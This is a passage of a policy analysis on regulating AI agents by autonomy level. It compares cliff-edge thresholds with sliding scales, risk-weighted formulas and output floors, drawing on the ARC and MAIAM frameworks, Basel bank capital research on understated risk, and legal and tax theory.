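*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) offers a tool for organisations that build their own agents. The organisation scores an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including autonomy, the actions it can take, data sensitivity, how long it retains information and whether anyone can reverse its actions. The organisation also assigns the agent one of Feng and colleagues' five autonomy levels. A score of 3 on any dimension, or level 5, puts the agent in the high-risk tier. An agent belongs in the low-risk tier only if it scores 1 on every dimension.

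The aim is to prevent an average from hiding a serious risk. The framework also calculates an average, supposedly to separate the medium tier from the low one, but this never changes an agent's tier. An average above 1 requires at least one score above 1, which already excludes the agent from the low tier.

The rule also puts very different agents in the same tier. An agent that can only read public documents but has long-term memory scores 3 on persistence, so it is grouped with one that moves money across a whole company without supervision. If each of the twelve dimensions had a 10 percent chance of scoring 3, independently of the others, about 72 percent of agents would be high-risk. A three-tier system would then work much like a single threshold with a few exemptions. The rule does prevent developers from compensating for a dangerous feature by improving a harmless one. Developers have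 the strongest incentive to game the score when an agent has exactly one 3, since removing it drops the agent a whole tier, and a weak incentive when it has several.

Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, propose tiers that determine who may use an AI system instead of what its developer must do. Anyone could use learning-tier systems, even anonymously. Users of exploration-tier systems would face registration and identity checks that tighten as capability rises, and only vetted organisations could use frontier-tier systems. An independent body would assess each system's capability, autonomy, area of use and safety record, and place it in the highest tier that any of these indicates. Toh and Jain score autonomy from 0 to 4. Systems that work for long periods with authority over external actions (level 3), or that can acquire resources or create other agents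 (level 4), move towards the frontier tier even if their capability alone would not put them there.

Their model also covers agents that lack a score. An agent not yet shown to be safe gets the narrowest access in its tier, or goes one tier higher until its developer supplies the evidence. In the running example, an untested agent would cost its developer an extra 3 million dollars a year instead of 12 million. The developer would still have a reason to get the agent tested quickly, but a delay by the evaluator would do less damage.

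The two frameworks can classify the same agent differently, as can the autonomy scales compared earlier. If an agent works for hours and asks for approval only before consequential steps, its autonomy is medium risk under ARC. On Toh and Jain's scale, it could be level 2 or level 3, depending on whether the approvals count as human checkpoints.

### Do the duties change enough at each boundary?

The calculation that more tiers mean smaller steps holds only if a regulator can divide the duties into equal parts. This is possible for bank capital because it is a quantity, and a surcharge can rise by 0.1 percentage points as easily as by 0.5. Most duties for AI developers are separate activities, so a new tier needs an activity that is worth requiring above the boundary but not below it.

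ARC's low tier calls for documentation, audit logs and basic human oversight. The medium tier adds limits on behaviour, closer monitoring and a way to shut the agent off, and the high tier adds outside validation. Outside validation is expensive, which is a good reason to reserve it for the riskiest agents. A way to shut the agent off probably costs little to add if the agent already keeps logs and has a human overseer. If so, a law could require it of every agent and merge the two lower tiers with little loss.

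In the running example, the same test would apply to a legislature that might require incident reports at 8 hours, outside testing at 11, continuous monitoring at 14 and a person on call at 17. It would have to explain why a 12-hour agent needs outside testing and a 10-hour agent doesn't, when the autonomy measurement often ranks the two in the wrong order. If it could defend only two of those differences, two steps of 6 million dollars each would still halve the withheld value, to 18 million dollars, provided the steps were at least 3 hours apart.

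The British vehicle laws put their main boundary at the point where the human can no longer prevent an accident, because that is where the facts change most. The nearest equivalent for AI agents is the point where a person with enough time and information no longer reviews consequential actions before they take effect. That line falls roughly between levels 4 and 5 on Feng and colleagues' scale, if users read what they approve.

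## Do sliding scales and risk weights remove the incentive to game the measure?

A sliding scale removes the reason to hold an agent back if it rises slowly enough, but it gives every developer on it a small reason to report a lower score. Suppose, with illustrative figures, that the legislature replaces the cliff-edge at 8 hours with a charge of 1 million dollars a year for each hour of time horizon between 8 and 20. The duties then reach their full cost of 12 million dollars at 20 hours. If each extra hour is still worth 2 million dollars a year to the developer, every hour between 8 and 20 earns 1 million more than it costs. Hours beyond 20 add no cost, so no developer gains by stopping early.

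Now suppose the charge rises by 3 million dollars for each hour between 8 and 12. The total is the same and the charge never jumps, but each of those four hours costs more than it earns. The table shows the net result of going past 8 hours, in millions of dollars a year.

| Horizon the agent could reach (illustrative) | Single threshold at 8 hours | 1 million per hour, 8 to 20 | 3 million per hour, 8 to 12 |
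|---|---|---|---|
| 9 hours | −10 | +1 | −1 |
| 11 hours | −6 | +3 | −3 |
| 13 hours | −2 | +5 | −2 |
| 15 hours | +2 | +7 | +2 |
| 21 hours | +14 | +14 | +14 |

Under the steep scale, developers hold back every agent that could reach between 8 and 14 hours, exactly as they do at the cliff-edge. If a scale charges s per hour up to a total of J, and an extra hour is worth v, then

held-back range = 0 if s is below v, and J / v if s is above v.

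A scale therefore has to spread its total over more than the 6 hours that the cliff-edge would hold back here. Even under a scale that is too steep, no developer loses more than 4 million dollars by crossing it. In the earlier example of agents already on the market, cutting one back cost its developer 6 million, so no developer would do so under the steep scale, whereas three did at the cliff-edge.

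A slope that works for one product can be too steep for another. The niche agent earns half a million dollars per extra hour, so a charge of 1 million dollars per extra hour would lead its developer to keep it just under 8 hours unless it could reach 32. Charging for each doubling of hours instead would help. If each doubling above 8 hours added 3 million dollars, the duties would reach 12 million at 128 hours, and the developer would stop at 8 only if the agent could reach no more than about 9.3. But a 16-hour agent would then carry 3 million dollars of duties instead of 8 million.

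These calculations assume that improving an agent takes no effort. If it does take effort, and the elasticity is 0.1 as before, a developer that would otherwise have reached 15 hours stops at about 14 when it keeps only half the value of each hour. Every developer on the scale reduces its agent's autonomy slightly, whereas a few developers near a cliff-edge reduce theirs a lot.

### Shading the score

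A developer on the gentle scale saves $1 million for each hour it cuts from its measured score without changing the product. Suppose cutting x hours this way costs $0.25x² million a year, so one hour costs $0.25 million and four hours cost $4 million. Nearly every developer with an agent between 10 and 21 hours will then cut its score by 2 hours, the point at which cutting slightly more would cost as much as it saves.

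At the cliff-edge, only developers whose agents could reach 8 to 16 hours respond, but they understate their agents' autonomy by up to 4 hours each. With one agent for each hour of potential autonomy, the understatement totals 24 hours under both the cliff-edge and the sliding scale. The scale is less wasteful, though, because developers spend about $12 million a year on disguise, compared with about $21 million at the cliff-edge. At the cliff-edge they also give up a total of 8 hours of real autonomy.

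If lowering the score cost a constant half a million dollars per hour, every developer with a true score of up to 32 hours would report 8, as under the single threshold, and the scale would achieve nothing. Its slope has to stay below the per-hour cost of the cheapest way to lower the score, whether that is limiting the agent or fooling the test.

Small reductions in scores under a sliding scale are harder to detect than bunching just below a threshold. If every developer lowers its score by about two hours, the whole distribution shifts and no cluster appears. Regulators therefore need other evidence of the true scores, as they do with banks.

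### How a default estimate becomes required capital

Bank capital rules provide the best evidence on whether firms shade their measurements when there is no threshold, because the largest banks supply the risk estimates that determine their own requirements. Basel I, the international agreement of 1988, sorted assets into groups with fixed risk weights from 0 to 100 percent and required capital of 8 percent of the weighted total. A loan of 100 euros to a company required 8 euros of capital, however likely the company was to default. Banks therefore had a reason to choose the riskier borrowers in each group, because those borrowers paid higher interest and their loans required no more capital.

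Basel II, which Germany introduced in 2007, offered banks a choice. Under the standard approach, a loan to a company without an external credit rating kept its weight of 100 percent. Under the internal ratings-based approach, the bank's own model estimated the probability that the borrower would default within a year, PD, and a formula converted that estimate into capital:

capital per euro lent = 1.06 × LGD × (D − PD) × m

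D = Φ((Φ⁻¹(PD) + 3.09 × √R) / √(1 − R))

LGD is the share of a loan the bank loses in a default, and regulators set it at 45 percent for ordinary unsecured loans in the simpler version of the approach. R measures how closely borrowers' fortunes move together, and m adjusts for the length of the loan. D is the share of such borrowers that would default in a year so bad that only one year in a thousand is worse. The formula subtracts PD because banks are supposed to cover ordinary losses separately.

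For a borrower with a PD of 0.06 percent, R is about 0.24, D is about 2.3 percent and m is about 1.7, which gives 1.9 euros of capital per 100 euros lent, a risk weight of 23 percent. For a PD of 0.53 percent, the capital is 6.1 euros and the risk weight is 76 percent. Raising the estimate by less than half a percentage point more than triples the capital, because the curve is steep for safe borrowers. It flattens as borrowers get riskier.

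### Did banks understate risk?

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, studied German loans of at least 1.5 million euros from 2008 to 2012. Of 1,603 banks, 45 chose the model-based approach, and supervisors approved their models one loan portfolio at a time. During the transition, a bank's estimates of the probability of default determined its capital requirements for some loans but not yet for others. A company that borrowed from two such banks might have a loan in each group.

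For the same company in the same year, the reported probability of default (PD) was 22 to 29 percent lower when it counted towards capital. At the median PD, that reduces the capital requirement by 12.5 to 17.5 percent. Losses and interest rates on these loans were similar or higher, so the banks were apparently charging borrowers for risk that they left out of their reports.

Behn and colleagues also grouped the loans by reported PD and compared the estimates with the defaults that followed. The last two columns give capital per 100 euros of unsecured lending.

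| Reported PD | Actual default rate compared with the estimate | Capital using the bank's estimate | Capital using actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.1 percent | almost 10 times as high | 1.9 | 6.1 |
| 0.1 to 0.4 percent | 4.5 times | 3.9 | 7.8 |
| 0.4 to 1.1 percent | 2.7 times | 6.7 | 9.4 |
| Above 1.1 percent | 1.2 times | 13.5 | 14.3 |

Basing capital requirements on actual defaults would have raised them by 34.7 billion euros, or 76 percent, with 24.4 billion of the increase coming from the group of loans reported as safest. Part of this pattern would appear even if banks made only honest mistakes, because sorting loans by the reported estimate puts accidental underestimates in that group. Comparing the same company under both regimes avoids this problem.

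The understatement came mostly from new loans. Existing borrowers' PDs hardly changed when their portfolios moved to the new approach, and supervisors would have noticed if they had. Banks underestimated default rates on loans made in the year after the reform by about 0.8 percentage points more in 2009 and 1 point more in 2010 than on loans made in the year before it. Behn and colleagues suggest that banks stopped recording unfavourable information that requires judgment, such as a poor opinion of a company's managers. This can make an approved model's inputs more favourable without changing the model itself.

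American evidence points the same way. Plosser and Santos (2014), in *Banks' Incentives and the Quality of Internal Risk Models*, compared the risk estimates that different banks made at the same time for large loans they had issued jointly. Banks with less capital reported lower risk. The gap in estimated probability of default reached one percentage point, enough to change the risk-weighted value of a typical loan by a third. The weaker banks' estimates were also worse at explaining the interest rates on the loans, which suggests that they were less informative as well as more optimistic. Plosser and Santos add that regulators had set no specific penalty for a poorly performing model.

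The two studies disagree about which loans' risk banks understate most. Plosser and Santos found more bias for risky borrowers and reasoned that the risk-weight curve is flat there, so a bank must change its estimate a lot to save capital. Behn and colleagues found more bias for safe borrowers, where a small change saves a lot. The same curve can explain either pattern, so neither is strong evidence of motive. Both studies found that banks short of capital understate risk more, which is better evidence.

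Some of the variation is also noise. *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) compared the PDs that nine large American banks assigned to loans they shared. The PDs differed substantially, but only a few banks were systematically high or low. A regulator that treated every low estimate as gaming would therefore accuse many honest banks.

### The output floor

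In 2017 the Basel Committee responded with an output floor, which limits how much a bank can save by using its own models. A bank's total risk-weighted assets must be at least 72.5 percent of what the standard approach would give:

risk-weighted assets = the larger of the model's total and 0.725 × the standard total.

The floor stops extreme understatement but misses moderate understatement. Suppose three banks each have a standard total of 100 billion euros, so the floor is 72.5 billion. The first has an honest model total of 90 billion, reports 75 billion and keeps the whole reduction. The second honestly reports 60 billion, and the floor raises its total to 72.5 billion. The third understates its total of 80 billion as 60 billion, but the floor lets it keep only 7.5 billion of the 20 billion reduction. Understatement of the size that Behn and colleagues measured within the same company,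 12.5 to 17.5 percent of capital, would often leave a bank above the floor. A bank already at the floor has no reason to understate further, but it also saves no capital by lending to safer companies.

Governments now disagree about whether to keep the output floor. The EU's rules raise it in steps from 50 percent in 2025 to 72.5 percent in 2030, though some temporary relief lasts longer. Walker (2025) reported in *EU banks face €500bn RWAs surge from full output floor* that the full floor would raise EU banks' risk charges by 8 percent on average by 2033. In March 2026 American regulators proposed replacing the model-based approach with one standardised method for banks with at least 700 billion dollars in assets, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* says the proposal would end the use of internal models for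 credit and operational risk and rejects the floor for market risk. The agencies took comments until 18 June, and final rules would take effect two calendar quarters after adoption, according to Fox Rothschild's *Federal Reserve and Banking Agencies Announce Sweeping Overhaul of Bank Capital Rules* (2026).

The American decision has put pressure on the EU. In October, Wilkes (2026), in *French regulator wants permanent changes to EU's output floor*, reported that Finnish and Dutch supervisors were resisting the French push for relief. Walker (2026), in *Rewriting the output floor*, found that making the temporary relief permanent would offer the biggest cut by 2033, while changes to the treatment of market risk would help some banks and hurt others. On 1 December, Alexander (2026), in *Senior French bank regulator calls for output floor reforms*, reported the French argument that model repairs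 had already dealt with the variation in risk weights.

If the French regulator is right, close supervision of models can replace a crude limit, but it has to continue for as long as banks gain from low estimates. Behn, Haselmann and Vig favour simpler rules. In a later review, *Model-Based Capital Regulation* (2025), they point to the advantages of leverage ratios, which require capital in proportion to a bank's total assets, without risk weights. A leverage ratio gives banks no risk estimates to understate, but it brings back the Basel I problem of requiring the same capital for safe and risky loans.

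An AI law that let developers use their own evaluations could borrow the floor from bank regulation. Suppose an official test puts an agent at 16 hours, which means duties costing 8 million dollars on the gentle scale, and the developer's own tests put it at 11 hours, which means duties costing 3 million. A floor of 72.5 percent of the official amount would set the cost at 5.8 million, so a low figure could save the developer at most 2.2 million instead of 5 million. The floor depends on an official test that the developer cannot easily influence. Banks have a simple version of such a test in the standard approach.

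### Which duties can grow by degrees?

The table shows which AI duties can grow by degrees, as bank capital can, and where that growth stops being smooth.

| Duty | What can grow | Where the growth stops being smooth |
|---|---|---|
| Fees | Dollars a year | Owing anything at all may require registration |
| Insurance | Minimum cover | An insurer has to be willing to sell it |
| Outside audits | Shorter intervals between audits | Each audit has a fixed set-up cost |
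| Monitoring | Share of actions that a person reviews | Small samples miss rare actions |
| Waiting period | Days between testing and release | Short-lived products lose the most |
| Licence | Nothing | The developer either holds one or doesn't |
| Published safety framework | Nothing, except its length and detail | Writing the first version is most of the work |

Increasing a duty smoothly doesn't guarantee that safety increases smoothly. If a person reviews a random share p of an agent's actions, the chance of catching at least one of n harmful actions is 1 − (1 − p)^n. Reviewing 10 percent gives a 65 percent chance of catching an agent that misbehaves ten times, but only a 10 percent chance of catching one disastrous transfer. For that kind of harm, reviewing every large transfer is better than reviewing a growing share of all actions.

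A waiting period has an unusual advantage, because it costs each developer in proportion to what its product earns. Suppose an agent earns v dollars a year for each hour of its horizon, stays on the market for L days including the wait, and must wait k days for each hour above 8. Its earnings are

v × h × (L − k(h − 8)) / 365,

and they rise with each extra hour as long as k(2h − 8) is less than L. The value v has dropped out. With a wait of 5 days per hour and a product that lasts a year, no developer holds back anywhere up to 20 hours, where the wait reaches 60 days. This is true of niche and popular agents alike. If a better model made the agent obsolete after 110 days, however, every developer would stop at 15 hours.

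All-or-nothing duties leave a cliff-edge inside a sliding scale, but it can be fairly small. Suppose a licence and a published framework cost 3 of the 12 million dollars and fall due at 8 hours, while the other 9 million accumulates evenly up to 20 hours. Each further hour then costs 0.75 million and leaves the developer 1.25 million, so the developer needs 3 / 1.25 = 2.4 hours beyond the threshold to recover the 3 million. Developers would withhold about 5.8 million dollars of value a year, compared with 36 million at the full cliff-edge. The legislature could remove the jump by requiring the framework from every developer, but then makers of the weakest agents would pay 3 million dollars each.

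### A risk-weighted formula for agents

A risk weight can combine several features of an agent, as the PD formula combines several features of a loan. One possible formula is

yearly duty = 20 dollars × (h / 8) × access weight × number of deployments.

The autonomy weight, h/8, equals 1 at 8 hours. The access weight is 0.5 for an agent that can only read, 1 for one that edits files and runs code, and 3 for one that moves money or changes live systems. A deployment is one customer account in which the agent runs. The figures are illustrative. The duty would pay for audits, monitoring and insurance.

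| Agent | Horizon | Access weight | Deployments | Yearly duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding assistant | 16 hours | 1 | 100,000 | 4 million dollars |
| Niche coding assistant | 16 hours | 1 | 25,000 | 1 million dollars |
| Document reader | 16 hours | 0.5 | 300,000 | 6 million dollars |
| Payments agent | 4 hours | 3 | 100,000 | 3 million dollars |
| In-house agent with control of live systems | 32 hours | 3 | 10 | 2,400 dollars |

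The formula solves the problem of niche products. An extra hour costs the developer of the popular coding assistant $250,000 and the developer of the niche one $62,500. If the hour is worth $2 million to the first developer and $500,000 to the second, each pays an eighth of what it gains, so neither gives up the extra hour.

It fails badly on the in-house agent, which has the longest horizon and the widest access but almost no deployments. A company that let such an agent run its own research would owe $2,400. Covering these cases would require a minimum duty that ignores deployments, which would bring back a threshold. Access also changes in steps. Adding payments to the popular coding assistant would raise its duty from $4 million to $12 million, giving its developer a strong reason to leave payments to another company's plug-in.

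Multiplying the weights can count one feature twice. An agent that loses its ability to run code moves from an access weight of 1 to 0.5, but it will also score lower on a test made up mostly of software tasks. If its time horizon fell from 16 to 4 hours, the duty would fall to an eighth of its former level, even though the legislature meant the loss of access to halve it. Evaluators could avoid this by testing every agent with the same tools and using the access weight only to reflect what the sold version can reach, but the time horizon would then describe a version that nobody uses.

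The formula also looks more exact than it is. The time horizon has a standard error of about half a doubling. If the access weights are equally uncertain and the count of deployments is off by about 10 percent, the combined error is roughly 0.7 of a doubling, or a factor of 1.65. The coding assistant's 4 million dollars could reasonably be anything from 2.4 to 6.6 million. An error in an access weight shifts the burden of a whole class of products, whereas an error in the horizon affects one agent. Another test may correct the horizon, but no test will reveal an error in the weight, because the weight is a judgment about harm.

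### Proportionate duties and the cost of running them

A law can require each developer to do what its particular risks justify, instead of applying a formula. In *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Ebers (2024) argues that the EU AI Act should work more in this way. He objects that the Act sorts systems into closed categories fixed in advance, with no case-by-case classification, little reliance on empirical evidence and no weighing of risks against benefits. He argues that this leads to too much regulation in some areas and too little in others, but he thinks the Commission can repair much of this with guidelines, delegated acts and technical standards. The paper was supported by CCIA Europe, an industry association whose members would gain from lighter duties, though the objection to closed categories also applies where they let a dangerous system escape.

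Teichmann (2026), in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, is more favourable to the Act and reads its high-risk rules as already containing a graduated duty. He compares them with the safety-law principle that a risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", under which a developer must keep reducing the risk until the burden of reducing it further would grossly outweigh the benefit. He proposes adjusting duties such as human oversight and cybersecurity to the severity and uncertainty of the risk.

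Suppose that reviewing 10 percent of an agent's actions costs $1 million a year and prevents $0.8 million of expected harm, and that extending the review to half of its actions costs another $4 million and prevents another $0.5 million. If "grossly" means that the cost is more than three times the benefit, the developer must review the 10 percent but may skip the extension. This test has no threshold to bunch at. But someone has to estimate the harm each precaution prevents, and the developer knows the most about it and gains from a low estimate, as banks do with probability of default (PD). Teichmann notes that the Act sets no numerical limit for harms such as bias or loss of privacy.

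Individual assessment also costs money. Suppose it costs half a million dollars per agent, and a simple formula misstates the duty by 30 percent on average. Assessing an agent with duties of 4 million dollars corrects an error of 1.2 million, which is worth the cost. For an agent with duties of 1 million, the error is only 0.3 million, less than the assessment costs. The break-even point is about 1.7 million dollars, so individual assessment makes sense only for large products.

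In banking, tailored treatment has favored the largest firms because it is expensive. Many banks that use the model-based approach have more than 100 risk models with thousands of parameters, which both the bank and its supervisor must keep checking. Only the largest German banks could afford this approach. After the reform, according to Behn and colleagues, those banks increased their lending by about 9 percent relative to other banks. A small AI developer could likewise end up with the standard duties while its largest competitors negotiated lower ones.

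### Would automated compliance lower the cost?

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, argues that AI systems will soon do much of the compliance work cheaply, including testing models for weaknesses, running safety evaluations, monitoring for incidents, filing transparency reports and training staff. It excludes physical security, tests that need human participants, and duties that software cannot speed up because they are measured in calendar time, such as a mandatory six-month wait before releasing a model's weights.

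Using AI to make compliance cheaper would shrink a cliff-edge as well as the cost of running a scale. Suppose testing and reporting account for $9 million of the $12 million in the running example, and AI does that work for a tenth of the price. The full duties then cost $3.9 million, the held-back range falls from 6 hours to about 2, and the value withheld falls from $36 million a year to $3.8 million. Cheap assessments would also let individual treatment break even for much smaller products.

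The paper proposes "automatability triggers", which delay a rule until AI can handle compliance. In its sample clause, the rule takes effect one month after the Commerce Secretary finds that a generally available tool can identify the models covered by the law for at most $10,000 per model, with false positive and false negative rates of at most 1 percent. If 10 of 2,000 models were dangerous, a tool with 1 percent error rates would catch nearly all 10 but also flag about 20 harmless ones, so two-thirds of its warnings would be wrong. The clause also requires a readable summary for human review, which would help people identify the false alarms.

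A trigger of this kind is itself an all-or-nothing threshold. The developers best placed to build the tool would be free of the duties until it existed, so they would have little reason to hurry. Independent vendors would have the opposite incentive, because they could expect customers once the duties took effect. The paper concedes that dangerous capabilities could arrive before the tools do, in which case the rule would come too late.

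It also suggests that regulators could inspect developers less often if they use approved compliance tools, and withdraw that benefit from anyone who feeds a tool misleading information. The frequency of inspection would then depend on how trustworthy a developer's evidence is. But AI could also lower the cost of shading. If a developer can use AI to search thousands of configurations for one that scores just low enough, taking an hour off the score might cost far less than the half a million dollars assumed earlier, and even a gentle slope would then reward shading.

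## When is a single threshold the better choice, and how can it be softened?

In economic theory, a single threshold is the worse choice by default. Slemrod concludes that notches, the tax equivalent of cliff-edges, lower welfare unless administrative cost or salience (how readily people notice and understand a rule) counts in their favour. He draws on James Mirrlees's 1971 theory of income tax, in which a government free to choose any schedule never sets a marginal rate above 100 percent. A cliff-edge amounts to a marginal rate far above that. The economist Peter Diamond explained that such a rate achieves nothing extra, because nobody stays in a range where earning another dollar costs more than a dollar.

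The same reasoning applies to the illustrative law, whose duties cost 12 million dollars a year from 8 hours up, when each extra hour is worth 2 million to the developer. If the legislature instead charged 2 million dollars for each hour between 8 and 14, developers of agents past 14 hours would still pay 12 million, and no developer would lose money by crossing 8. The case for a single threshold therefore depends on factors that Mirrlees's model leaves out.

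### The cost of covering each agent

Fixed costs are a reason to set lighter rules for smaller firms, and they can also justify exempting some agents altogether. Many laws exempt small cases for this reason. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites federal rules that exempt businesses with revenue below $500,000 from some record-keeping, and others that partly exempt businesses with at most 10 employees from keeping injury logs.

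This argument justifies only a small cliff-edge. Suppose covering an agent costs its developer 1 million dollars a year on top of the duties, and each dollar spent on duties prevents 3 dollars of harm (illustrative figures). On the gentle scale, duties cost 1 million dollars for each hour above 8, so they cost half a million for an agent at 8.5 hours. Covering that agent costs 1.5 million dollars in total and prevents 1.5 million of harm, so covering weaker agents isn't worthwhile. The burden should therefore jump by 1.5 million dollars at 8.5 hours. That jump holds back agents that could reach up to 10 hours, compared with 14 under the full cliff-edge.

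Louis Kaplow, a Harvard law professor, has analysed exemptions for small firms. He found that exempt firms may cause a disproportionate share of the harm, partly because the exemption draws harmful activity towards them. He also found that the incentive for firms to shrink below the threshold can be either too weak or too strong.

In the example, stopping at 8 hours to avoid the duties can leave society worse or better off, because the duties use up real resources. Suppose an 8-hour agent without duties causes 18 million dollars of harm a year, a 9-hour agent with duties causes 5 million, and a 15-hour agent with duties causes 25 million. A developer that could reach 9 hours stops at 8. This saves 12 million dollars of duties but loses 2 million of value and adds 13 million of harm, so society loses 3 million. A developer that could reach 15 hours goes ahead. Stopping at 8 would have lost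 14 million of value but saved 12 million of duties and avoided 7 million of harm, so society would have gained 5 million.

An exemption also saves money only if regulators can tell cheaply who qualifies. The California report suggests judging any measure by when its value becomes known, how hard it is to measure and whether outsiders can verify it. Developers can estimate training compute before training begins, but an agent's time horizon can't be measured until the agent is built. A threshold in hours therefore can't trigger duties about training, and every agent that might exceed it has to be tested. Letting developers decide whether the law covers them would be cheaper, but the report attributes widespread non-compliance with an earlier New York AI rule to this approach.

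### Salience

Slemrod also suggests that a jump may be justified because it attracts attention, though he found little evidence about this. People do misread gradual schedules. He estimates that at least half of the undergraduates starting his public finance course think the kinks in the US income tax are notches, and that about a quarter still think so at the end. But governments can run complicated schedules. In 2010 Germany's marginal tax rate rose continuously from 14 to 24 percent for incomes between 8,004 and 13,469 euros.

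Having an easily noticed threshold matters less in AI law, because the companies that have to respond employ engineers and lawyers. Customers might find "above 8 hours" easier to use than an exact score, but a regulator could publish that label without attaching duties that cost $12 million.

### Duties and risks that jump

All-or-nothing duties justify a jump in compliance costs only as large as the cost of those duties, such as the 3 million dollars for a licence and a published framework in the earlier example. A single threshold makes sense when an all-or-nothing duty makes up most of the law, as approval before release would under the MONITOR Act.

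A jump in the risk itself would be a stronger reason. If expected harm to other people rose by 12 million dollars a year at 8 hours, a cliff-edge of the same size would make developers take that harm into account, and those that stopped short would be right to do so. Time horizon doesn't seem to work like this. Consider a harmful job that would take a person 30 hours. If b = 1 in METR's curve, as in the earlier example, an agent with a time horizon of h hours completes a task of t hours with probability

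h / (h + t).

Even for one specific danger, the risk rises gradually. An AI's chance of completing the 30-hour job is 21 percent at a time horizon of 8 hours, 35 percent at 16 hours and 50 percent at 30 hours.

A single threshold is reasonable at the point where a person stops reviewing an agent's consequential actions, the boundary that the British vehicle laws suggested, because the risk jumps there. If reviewers catch 90 percent of the harmful actions, removing the reviewers lets ten times as many through, however capable the agent is.

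### Keeping agents below the threshold

Some legislators may want no agent above 8 hours. A fixed cost won't reliably achieve this, because a developer will pay it whenever the agent is valuable enough. Stopping an agent that could reach 40 hours would take duties costing more than 64 million dollars a year if each extra hour is worth 2 million, and more than 384 million for the popular agent, whose extra hours are worth 12 million each. A ban would stop both. The aim of deterrence therefore supports a sharp line with a ban above it, but only weakly supports a sharp increase in testing and paperwork.

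### A notch that raises welfare

*Tax Evasion, Efficiency, and Bunching in the Presence of Enforcement Notches* (Hungerman, 2021) describes a case in which a notch does better than a smooth tax. The government checks incomes up to a certain level, such as the wages an employer has reported, and tolerates evasion above it. People who earn more bunch at that level by reporting exactly that amount. Their tax no longer depends on what they earn, so they work as much as they would with no tax.

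Hungerman simulated this system with 1,000 people, most of whom earned more than the notch. With an elasticity of 0.25, a 70 percent tax enforced only up to the notch raised the same revenue as a 33.1 percent tax that nobody could evade, and social welfare was 1.42 percent higher. Under his labour supply formula, the 33.1 percent tax makes everyone work about 10 percent less than they would without tax. The 70 percent tax makes people below the notch work about 26 percent less but does not change how much people above it work.

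The simulation assumes that the government catches all evasion below the notch and none above it, and that taxpayers know this. Hungerman notes that a real tax authority would be tempted to break its promise not to audit high earners. The welfare measure also gives no extra weight to the poor, who pay 70 percent of their income while the rich pay a fixed sum.

Hungerman calls his notch the mirror image of thresholds where costs rise, and cites a 2020 study by Lockwood, who found that bunching at notches in tax rates lowers welfare. A cliff-edge for AI agents resembles Lockwood's case because the burden rises at the threshold. Hungerman's mechanism does apply to the sliding scale above 20 hours, where the burden no longer grows and a developer keeps the full value of each extra hour.

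### The legal theorists' dispute

Legal scholars debate the same choice in terms of fairness and error. In *The Bumpiness of Criminal Law* (2016), Kolber calls the relationship between a legal input and an output smooth when a gradual change in one causes a gradual change in the other, as with a dimmer switch and a lamp. He calls it bumpy when a small change in the input sometimes has a dramatic effect and sometimes none. He introduced the distinction in *Smooth and Bumpy Laws* (2014) and thinks the law should more often be smooth. Eisenberg's *Discontinuities in Criminal Law* similarly observes that proportionality seems to call for smooth punishments, yet many are bumpy.

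*Line Drawing in the Dark* (Kolber, 2021) gives an example from American accident law. Many states used to deny all compensation to a victim who was even slightly at fault, but most now reduce it in proportion to the fault. A victim who was 10 percent at fault for a $100,000 loss would once have received nothing and would now receive $90,000.

Kolber mainly argues that small errors have small consequences under a smooth law but can have enormous ones under a bumpy law. This is a serious problem for autonomy scores, where a typical error is half a doubling. An agent with a true horizon of 7.1 hours might score 10 hours. Its developer would pay 12 million dollars too much at the cliff-edge, but only 2 million too much on the gentle scale.

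Segev (2021), in *Continuity in Morality and Law*, reconstructs the argument for smooth laws. Morality usually varies by degree and the law should usually track morality, so the law should often vary by degree. Segev accepts the first premise, though only by rejecting the common view that right acts differ sharply from wrong ones. He doubts the second because a simple law may fit individual cases less well but prevent more harm, or it may cost less and free money to protect other people. In his example, the justified driving speed depends on the driver, the car, the road, the weather and the reason for the trip, but the law sets one speed limit. He thinks that, without detailed evidence about the effects of particular laws, the law is as likely to be too continuous as not continuous enough.

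Kolber accepts that bumpy laws are sometimes better. For example, American police can arrest someone in public without a warrant if they have good reason to suspect a felony. The line between felonies and lesser crimes is a poor measure of seriousness, but he finds it hard to think of a rule that officers could apply more easily.

Katz and Sandroni's *Disorder and Discontinuity in Law and Morality* (2021) makes the more basic objection that giving a borderline case 60 percent of the usual treatment assumes people can rank such cases by degree, which it argues is generally impossible. This is a problem for a law that weighs autonomy together with tools, reach and data access, as the EU's criteria for systemic risk do. It has less force against obligations keyed to a time horizon, which at least ranks agents. Fox and Goldin's *Sharp Lines and Sliding Scales in Tax Law* (2020) finds that sliding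 scales are frequently feasible in tax law, where many quantities are numerical, and often serve the law's goals better than sharp lines.

### Notice, equal treatment and cheap decisions

Defenders of bright lines also say that people should be able to know in advance what the law requires. This is an argument for precise rules, and a precise rule need not contain a jump. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, compare specific rules for frontier AI with broad principles such as "AI systems should be safe". Rules give developers more certainty and are easier to enforce, but they go out of date quickly and encourage box-ticking. They recommend starting mostly with principles, because regulators still understand the risks poorly, and adding rules over time. Whether a burden jumps is a separate choice:

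| | Burden jumps | Burden grows gradually |
|---|---|---|
| Precise rule | All duties from 8 hours | 1 million dollars for each hour above 8 |
| Broad standard | A careless driver pays for all the harm, a careful one for none | Each side bears the loss in proportion to its fault |

Kolber regards the two choices as only superficially related, while Segev thinks both depend on the same considerations. Kolber seems to be right about notice, since a developer can read a price per hour as easily as a threshold.

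The argument from equal treatment has the same weakness. A fixed line stops an official from favouring one developer over another, but so does a fixed formula. The line also puts the same obligations on a 9-hour agent and a 90-hour agent, but very different ones on agents at 7.9 and 8.1 hours.

The main advantage of a single threshold is that it makes decisions easier, because an official needs to know only which side of the line an agent is on. If a quick test with an error of half a doubling puts an agent at 16 hours, there is only about a 2 percent chance that an agent at the threshold would have scored so high, so nobody needs to test it again. On the gentle graduated scale, the same score is consistent with duties of 3.3 to 12 million dollars.

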